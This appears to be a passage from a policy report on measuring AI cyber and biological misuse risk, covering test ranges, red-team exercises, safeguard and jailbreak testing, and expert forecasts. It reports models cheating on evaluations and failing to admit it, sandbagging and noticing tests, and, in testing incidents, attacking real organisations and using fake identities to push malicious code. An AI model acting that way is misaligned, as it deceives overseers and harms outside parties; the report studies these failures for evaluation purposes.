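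This is a particular problem for open-weight models. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the performance of the open-weight models in its July comparison, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. They trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on its tests. The Kimi K3 assessment was quicker and covered fewer tests. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can train it further on hacking tasks, so an early test gives at best a lower bound on what attackers will be able to do with it.

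### Networks without defenders

Ranges are easier than well-defended networks in other ways. The Last Ones has no one watching for intruders and no defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for steps that would set off alarms. The range's designers also built in a route to the goal, while a real network may not have one, or an attacker may spend weeks looking for it.

Even a small chance of detection adds up over 32 steps. If each step carried a 5% risk that defenders would notice and shut the attacker out, a model that otherwise never failed would finish only 19% of the time:

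> 0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

At 1% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Nobody has published these probabilities for AI attackers, and they would vary widely between a bank and a small clinic. Being caught would make it harder to try again, so an attacker could not count on dozens of attempts at one victim. An attacker with no particular target could still spread the attempts over many networks.

UK AISI therefore limits its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended systems. It plans to build ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack. It also needs these because ranges without defences will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

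The missing defences make a model look more dangerous than it is, while tight budgets and weak elicitation make it look less dangerous. Officials have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. They can treat a success on a range as proof that a model can carry out a long attack when nobody resists, but a failure with a small budget is much weaker evidence that it can't.

### Cheating, and models that notice the test

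Some apparent successes come from cheating. Every model that UK AISI checked tried to cheat on some of its cyber exercises, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the testing software instead of the target. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, with the other three models in between. More capable models did not cheat more often.

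Undetected cheating would inflate a score. If a model honestly solved 40% of its tasks and got the answer by cheating in another 10%, a grader that checks only the flag would record 50%. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff read the transcripts behind the institute's published results and that, as far as they know, no successful cheating was counted in those results. Reading transcripts takes time, which testers often lack before a release. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers can't rely on asking the model instead, because models did not reliably admit to cheating.

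A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose. Researchers have shown that models can do this when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found no model doing it unprompted. But agents can find clues that they are being tested. In April 2026, the institute described an agent that worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff from inside a sealed test environment.

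A model that believes it is in a simulation may also attack more freely than it otherwise would. When Anthropic re-created one of its own testing incidents in a simulation, two of its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Such tests are therefore a reasonable measure of what a model can do when instructed, but a poor guide to what it would do in ordinary use.

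### Tests that reached real systems

In several tests in 2026, AI models broke into real systems. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved several of its models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) was published on July 30, and the company later found a fourth incident, from January. In all four, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left it available.

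Anthropic at first mainly blamed the faulty setup, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that some had ignored considerable evidence that the targets were real. Mythos 5 went furthest. When researchers re-ran parts of its attempt with stronger hints that the systems were real, it generally kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

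UK AISI had its own incident that month. It had given models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to match what a capable attacker could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 carried out 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, but the model also went beyond the task's limits in runs where it had everything it needed.

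These incidents provide evidence that a range cannot provide, because the targets were real and nobody had planted a route into them. They show that models could break into at least some working systems without a person guiding them. They do not give a success rate, because nobody chose the targets to be representative and the victims' defences may have been unusually weak. The ranges also leave out people like the maintainer who rejected the code in UK AISI's case.

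Containing the models better may make the tests less realistic. UK AISI had allowed internet access because attackers download tools and look things up. It now requires staff to justify access for each test and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring that can block actions. If the controls also block useful tools, scores could fall even though the model has not changed. Testers would have to re-run older models under the same restrictions to tell whether a lower score came from the restrictions or the model.

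## Red-team exercises by weapons and security experts

A program can check whether a model has stolen a file from a simulated network, but not whether an attack plan would work or whether an answer about a warhead is correct. Those judgements need people with the right expertise, and agencies and developers get them from red-team exercises. The name covers three different tests:

| Exercise | Who takes part | What they score | What a result can show |
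|---|---|---|---|
| Attack planning | Teams playing attackers, some with a model and some without | How workable the written plans are | Whether a model improves the plans of teams like these |
| Specialist probing | Weapons scientists or security staff, often with clearances | Whether the model's output is correct, sensitive or new | What the model knows or can do in expert hands |
| Safeguard testing | People skilled at getting past a model's defences | What they got the model to do, and with how much effort | How hard the released product is to misuse |

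### RAND's attack-planning study

RAND, an American research organisation, ran an early exercise of the first type with models from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 15 three-person teams, called cells. Twelve of these, the red cells, worked on four scenarios whose attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one red cell had only the internet and two also had a language model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B". RAND assigned the cells at random and aimed to give each red cell a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone used to language models.

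The cells had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. They used no classified information and did no laboratory work. Four biology experts and four security experts then marked the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The experts gave provisional marks, met for two days to hear the reasons for the lowest and highest marks on each plan, and then marked the plans again.

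RAND combined the biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product, so a high score in one could only partly make up for a low score in the other. A cell that scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations received 2.37 overall, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

Plans from red cells with a model scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for those without, and the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.64). No plan was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack.

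With only 12 red cells, the study could have missed a modest effect. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. Scores varied so much between cells that a similar study would need about 13 cells with a model and 13 without to detect a one-point gain reliably. Detecting a half-point gain would take about 50 of each and up to 24,000 hours of work.

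Results from the other three cells, which all worked on the same scenario, depended heavily on the team. Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, while a "black" cell consisted of experienced model users. With LLM B, one crimson cell scored 1.25 and the black cell scored 5.24, the highest mark in the exercise. The comparison favors the black cell because only four experts marked its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' marks by more than half a point on average. But the gap is still many times larger than the difference between having a model and not having one. According to the chat logs and interviews, the black cell did well on biology mainly because its members read the published research carefully. Skill at jailbreaking doesn't seem to explain the gap.

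RAND also could not separate the limits of the models' knowledge from the effect of their refusals. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. LLM B answered more readily, but some users lost time checking its answers. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither this study nor OpenAI's GPT-4 trial should count as conclusive.

RAND's null result can't be assumed to apply to current models, because Anthropic's trial with Mythos Preview showed significant gains. RAND also found that nobody produced a workable plan, and that finding has held up better. Anthropic's Mythos 5 teams, which had a similar mix of skills to RAND's red cells, did not produce one either.

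### Answers that only cleared staff can judge

Nuclear weapon design is secret, so Anthropic needed the NNSA's cleared staff to judge Claude's answers about it. The agency began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the pilot later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that Anthropic did not disclose the findings. Publishing even a list of right and wrong answers could be dangerous, because it would confirm which ideas about weapon design are correct.

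Exercises like this can also overstate the help an outsider would get, because a weapons scientist knows which questions to ask and can recognise a useful sentence in a page of mistakes. A control group of physicists without clearances would help. They could answer the same questions from public sources, and the examiners could mark both sets of answers without knowing which came from the model.

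The partners did produce a classifier that staff without clearances could use to flag worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic says that, after a year of testing, the NNSA listed signs that distinguish these conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the contents with Anthropic, which used the list to build the classifier.

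Anthropic and the NNSA had to check the classifier without exposing users' conversations or the NNSA's secrets. Anthropic's staff took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more artificial ones, over 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's results on these prompts, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. The classifier was already running on some of Claude's traffic by the time of the public announcement, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) covered that August.

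In the test, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful and only about 80 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 4%.

Even a much lower false-positive rate would matter in real use, where harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear topics are harmful and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would catch about 95 harmful conversations and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. In practice, the filter flagged some innocent conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic identified these mistakes with a second system that summarises several flagged conversations together. The filter also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who did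 not know it was running.

None of this shows how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons, because a filter can flag a dangerous question whether or not the model could answer it. The NNSA's findings on what Claude knows remain secret, and the partnership has been politically fragile. In March 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its uses and contracts (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Other developers may still be able to use the method, since Anthropic said it would share it with the Frontier Model Forum.

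### Senator Warner's account of Mythos

Agencies can also let their own security staff use a model against government systems. On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the Senate Banking Committee's notice of the hearing, lists four witnesses from a trade association and three research institutes. None was from the NSA, so the hearing received Rudd's account only through Warner.

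An unnamed US official gave a weaker account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure systems and that it had found vulnerabilities within hours, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

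Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later said it would be a mistake to take the remark literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* adds that Warner was arguing for mandatory testing before release, which gave him a reason to choose a striking example.

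To treat the remark as a measurement, officials would need to know:

- how many systems the testers tried, and how they chose them
- whether "broke into" meant finding a flaw, gaining a foothold or taking control
- what access, passwords or source code the testers started with
- how much of the work people and other tools did
- how long the same team would have taken without Mythos.

The last point matters most for uplift. Suppose an NSA team usually needs 120 working hours to get into a system but only six with Mythos, making it 20 times faster. If an older model would already have cut the time to eight hours, Mythos made the team only about 1.3 times faster than it would have been with that model. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders made a similar point in a letter to the administration that month, calling the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not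 uniquely good".

Even the unnamed official's version would be an important result, because these systems should be much better defended than the simulated networks in public tests. But outsiders can't tell from it how Mythos compares with other models. This problem may become more common, because the NSA is taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. The NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

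### Testing the safeguards

Unlike a capability test, a safeguard test measures how much of a model's ability users can reach with its safeguards on.

In the earlier example, a model raises beginners' chance of success from 5% to 15%. If its safeguards stop nine users in ten, and those nine do as well as they would have with a search engine, the average success rate falls to 6%. But the tenth user still has a 15% chance, and a determined attacker is more likely than most people to get past the safeguards.

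Officials may therefore need both tests to decide what to do about a model. A jailbreak does little harm if the model has little dangerous ability, but if it has a lot, officials need to know whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes policies under which developers assess capability first and add safeguards if the system could enable serious harm without them. The safeguard result matters little for open-weight models because users can remove the protections.

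Government testers often get more help than an attacker would. Between May and August 2025, UK AISI tested whether people could misuse GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent for biological harm. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, access to its internal monitoring models and versions of the models without guardrails. An unguarded version is useful for comparison because a jailbroken model may give vaguer or less accurate answers than it could. For similar work, Anthropic let government testers see the scores its classifiers gave each attempt, which helped them refine their attacks.

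If testers with all this help fail to get past the safeguards, that is fairly strong evidence that the safeguards work. If they succeed, an outsider without that help might still need much longer to find the same way past them.

A fixed set of prompts is cheaper than a red-team exercise and makes it easier to compare models. *FORTRESS* (2025) consists of 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, covering weapons, terrorism and other crime. Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions for marking the answer. Each also has a harmless counterpart, used to identify models that get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. The prompts draw only on unclassified information, so they cannot test whether a model would reveal a real weapons secret.

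A fixed set also can't show what happens when an attacker learns from each failure. Even without learning, persistence helps. If safeguards block 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once:

> 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Monitoring can reduce this risk if the developer notices the repeated attempts and closes the account. A test that counts only blocked prompts would not measure that protection.

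Published verdicts on safeguards rarely include enough detail for readers to check them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI's researchers tested the model's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it doesn't give the number of testers, hours or attempts. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is public only in redacted form, partly because some details could help attackers. Developers have good reason to withhold their methods, but it would help an attacker little to know, for example, that 20 people spent 500 hours and unlocked three tasks out of 50. Without such figures, readers can't tell whether a statement that nobody has found a serious jailbreak reflects strong safeguards or a short search.

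### Rating a jailbreak

The number of jailbreaks that testers find is a poor measure of danger, because jailbreaks differ in what they unlock. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and some jailbreaks unlock only these. Others unlock one harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

On June 30, 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four parts:

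| Part | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond their existing tools |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

In a fuller draft the following month, Anthropic added up the four scores to place each jailbreak on a five-level Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level set by this sum, for example if a jailbreak has exposed a critical unknown flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

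Capability gain measures what a jailbroken model adds to what attackers could already do. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In its example, no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that let a model find it then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

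Anthropic had an interest in this counterfactual test, which made the bypass reported before the June export order look minor. Anthropic had found that weaker models could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 did in that report. The principle is still sound, since blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere protects very few people. But testers could easily apply it too narrowly. A jailbreak demonstrated on an easy flaw may also work on hard ones that nobody tried, so testers would have to try it on tasks that weaker models cannot do to measure the gain properly.

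Because the scores are added, a technique that gives experts a large gain but is narrow and secret could get the same total as one that gives a small gain but is broad and public. Reviewers can correct for this by raising the level, but the result then depends more on their judgement. The score can also change without any change to the model, because a secret technique becomes easier to discover once somebody publishes it.

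The US government could use a scale like this to decide when to act. In June, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that the government collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess their severity and respond accordingly. In an August letter released by Sen. Mark Warner's office, five senators similarly asked how officials will distinguish isolated jailbreaks from fixable vulnerabilities and from abilities that create unacceptable risk (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

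Any such system would depend on researchers reporting what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic's new programme for Fable 5 lets anyone submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, but does not pay for reports or cover biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

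## Expert forecasts and intelligence estimates

Tests can measure what a model does and how much it helps volunteers, but not how many people would try to use it in an attack, whether they could get the other things they need, or how much harm they would do. Adversaries hide their plans, and the worst attacks are too rare to provide much data. Officials fill these gaps with the written judgements of intelligence analysts, or with expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining probability estimates from specialists.

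Waiting for real events would do little to show whether an estimate of the risk is right. If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance that ten years will pass without one. If the annual chance is five times higher, that figure is still 86%.

### How a structured elicitation works

Most of these exercises descend from the Delphi method of the 1960s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on simulating expert panels with AI, lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Several recent AI studies use a variant called IDEA, for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate".

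The organisers begin by splitting the route to harm into steps. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, did this for criminals who trick a large company's staff with targeted emails, install malicious software, and then steal data or money:

> expected annual damage = groups × attempts per group × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × damage per success

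Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of getting in, of getting the software to work, and of reaching the final goal. Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, p₁, p₂ and p₃ are 40%, 25% and 50%, and each success costs the victim $20 million. That gives ten successes and $200 million in damage a year. If an AI model raises p₂ to 50% and changes nothing else, the damage doubles.

Experts have to estimate each chance on the assumption that the earlier steps worked. A company that falls for the email may have weak defences elsewhere too, so the average company is a poor guide to the later steps. Multiplying the estimates also compounds any error they share. If a panel overestimates all six quantities by 20%, its answer will be about three times the correct figure.

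Each expert makes their first estimates privately, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person in the room. Under the IDEA procedure, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. They read each other's numbers and reasons, discuss them, and revise their own estimates in private. The organisers then combine the revised estimates, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out.

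The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts do not have to agree. In the malware exercise, the organisers said criminals had a 25% chance of success without AI. One expert estimated that help from a fairly weak model would raise this to 75%, then lowered the estimate to 30% after the discussion.

### Combining the estimates

Suppose three experts put the chance of an attack at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The combined estimate depends heavily on how the organisers calculate it:

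| Method | Combined estimate | If the highest estimate were 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| Median | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 1.3% |

For the last method, the organisers convert each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiply the three odds, take the cube root and convert the result back into a probability. If officials had agreed to restrict a model at 2%, they would restrict it under the arithmetic mean but not under the other two methods.

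The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody can tell which, because there is a one-in-three chance that the risk is 10%. The median protects against an extreme answer from someone who misread the question. The geometric mean of odds is much less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to a very high estimate, but a very low one can lower it a lot. If the lowest estimate were 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall from 1% to 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change.

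For forecasts of a catastrophe, the arithmetic mean is probably the safer default, provided the organisers have checked that the extreme answers are not mistakes. They should choose the method before they see the estimates and publish every individual answer, so that they can't pick the method that gives the result they want.

### From benchmark scores to risk

A benchmark score is of little use for judging risk until somebody estimates what attackers could do with a model that achieves it. In the pilot malware exercise, Murray and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from CyBench. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated criminals' chance of success with a model that could reliably solve that task but none harder.

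The experts thought the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that had mastered CyBench would raise it to 40–65%. Mythos Preview has since solved every CyBench task, so the higher range is now relevant. But only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of them because they had misread what was asked. The experts had 15 minutes per task.

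The experts worked in two groups with identical materials. On the second task, the first group's final estimates ranged from 35% to 45% and the second group's from 27% to 28%. Members of the first group argued that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Members of the second thought that isolated puzzles had little to do with the messy work of making malware. Discussion narrowed the range within each group but left the two groups far apart. An agency that convened only the second group would have seen near-perfect agreement and could have wrongly concluded that the estimate was precise.

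Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the approach to nine cyber attack scenarios. Nine of the 43 experts they invited took part. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, because it required up to 50 estimates from each person. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds.

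For the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did, but one model played all five, so they probably share its mistakes and their agreement is weak evidence.

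The results suggest the models of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their work is more useful for finding where experts disagree, which was mostly over quantities. It also exposed some careless answers. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

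In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to turn calculations like these into thresholds that all developers could share. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased cybercrime by 1% would therefore add about $5 billion in harm a year, with a corresponding interval from $1 billion to $10 billion. California's AI safety law treats more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident as catastrophic, so officials can't compare that threshold directly with these annual totals.

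Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other cyber inputs themselves, as illustrations. They found too little evidence in biology to propose a number.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The laboratory trial with novices offered a rare chance to score forecasts on this subject. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results came out: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The table gives the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

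| | Internet only | With AI | Implied uplift in percentage points | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were furthest off, but mainly because they expected novices to do well without AI. Specialists may forget how hard their techniques were to learn. The virologists expected a smaller proportional improvement from AI than the superforecasters did.

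The trial is stronger evidence that forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do than that they overestimated uplift. The upper end of its 95% confidence interval for the difference was a gain of 6.9 percentage points, just below the 8 points implied by the superforecasters' medians, and the trial could not rule out a doubling. The comparison between types of forecaster is also uncertain, since the groups were small and no difference was statistically significant.

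Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. The median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

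If a repeat of the trial found a much larger effect, with AI raising laboratory success from 5% to 25%, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%, a proportionally smaller increase. That makes sense, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and some of the outbreaks the forecasters were estimating would be accidents in professional laboratories.

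### If AI could do this, how much would the risk rise?

An earlier panel had estimated how particular AI abilities would change the risk. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. These are the median expert's estimates of the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

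| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards combine protection against jailbreaks, a requirement that leading models stay closed, and a legal duty on companies that make DNA to order to screen customers and orders. The median expert thought that together they would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. That estimate is an opinion rather than a test result, and companies have continued to release strong open-weight models. Officials therefore can't use the 0.4% figure as an estimate of current risk.

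In the second and third rows, the experts estimated a slightly lower risk from half of non-experts being able to make a virus than from a high score on a written test, though the former should be more alarming. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that the experts had only a rough idea of how much each development mattered.

Officials also shouldn't treat the gap between 0.3% and 1.5% as the risk that one model adds, because the higher estimate probably includes the effects of other AI advances. The experts had to assume that AI matched the virologists by early 2026, and if it did, AI was probably advancing quickly in other ways too.

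Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. By the median expert's reasoning, this should have raised the risk estimate to about 1.5%. When Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel later that year, its median was still 0.3%, even though their definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. This is a reason to doubt that people will change their minds after a result as they said they would, but it does not prove inconsistency because the panels were different.

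### Too much uplift, too little progress

Forecasters underestimated how soon models would reach a given score on the written test and overestimated how much a high-scoring model would help novices in the laboratory trial. These errors are compatible because test scores and the benefit to novices are separate measures.

The two errors partly cancel out in an estimate of the risk in 2025, but they may not in estimates for later years. An error about the pace of progress grows with time, while the gap between test scores and laboratory results may shrink as models give better advice. Lowering every forecast of AI risk because of one disappointing trial would therefore be a mistake.

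After learning the trial's results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The increase is about three more successes among 77 people after four years of progress, which looks too low given the forecasters' record of underestimating the pace of progress. The middle half of their forecasts for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%. This narrow range shows agreement rather than accuracy, since chance alone could easily shift the result by 3 percentage points in a group of 77.

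Extending a trend can predict benchmark scores better than judgement can. Meserole cites researchers who, in early 2025, extended the trend in scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, and predicted a top score of 87% in early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview scored 93% in April. No similar trend exists for attacks, so estimates of harm still depend mostly on judgement.

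### Choosing and scoring the experts

People who agree to spend weeks estimating AI risk may be more worried about it than colleagues who decline. Williams and colleagues recruited participants partly from AI-biosecurity workshops and think tanks, where few people are likely to consider the risk trivial. Including generalist forecasters helps, but they rely on the specialists' published work and so may repeat its mistakes.

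Experts who read the same papers add less information than their number suggests. If n experts are equally reliable and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they are worth this many independent experts:

> n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average forecast of 46 experts is only about as accurate as that of two independent experts. Security agencies have the same problem when their analysts all rely on one intelligence report. The analysts may know things about an adversary that no public panel knows, but if the report is wrong, they will probably all be wrong.

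Agencies could score experts on questions that will be answered soon, such as the result of the next trial. METR recommends recording predictions before a trial, which also stops people from claiming afterwards that they expected the result. But skill at predicting trial results may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. The 15 people who best predicted the Active Site results gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far from the full panel's 0.3%, and nobody knows yet which estimate was more accurate.

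### Probability words in intelligence assessments

Intelligence bodies usually express probabilities in words instead of numbers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses a fixed scale called the "probability yardstick", which assigns each term a range of probabilities. The examples in the table come from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, except for the "likely" example. That example comes from remarks by the centre's chief executive, reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

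| Term | Probability | Judgement about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | No example |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Attackers develop fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
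| Likely | 55–75% | Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI-enabled tools give more states and groups the means to break into computers |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI keeps making parts of cyber intrusions more effective |

Because there are gaps between the ranges, analysts have to commit to one term or another. The scale also makes clear that "unlikely" means roughly a three-in-ten chance, when many people would take it to mean that they could ignore a threat. But public announcements can omit these terms. In November 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that ransomware with AI-powered malware would hit critical British infrastructure by 2028, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says*. The headline of the NCSC's own news release, *Cyber chief*, gives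 no probability and describes the country as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

Intelligence analysts can use classified evidence about what attackers intend, which no benchmark measures. Outsiders can't see this evidence and must judge the assessments by their record, but the wording makes this hard. In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted how much AI would help three classes of attacker over two years. For moving through a network after breaking in, it forecast "minimal uplift" for states and organised criminals and none for less-skilled hackers. By June 2026, according to Meserole, groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents in every stage of their operations, including moving through networks. But June 2026 was a few months after the forecast period ended, and nobody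 has measured the uplift, so it is impossible to say whether "minimal" was wrong.

The 2025 judgement on fully automated attacks is just as hard to score. In the testing incidents of July 2026, models broke into real organisations without a person guiding them. But no hostile group had launched those attacks, and the NCSC had not defined "advanced". Even a clear case would not refute the judgement, because events given a three-in-ten chance should happen three times in ten. Checking the analysts' calibration would require dozens of predictions, each with a deadline and a definition of what counts.

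Public statements are often vaguer still. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) jointly warned that advanced models were likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months. The warning gave no amount or end date, so almost any outcome would be consistent with it. The language of Britain's NCSC has since become more urgent. In December it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

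### Warning indicators for foreign models

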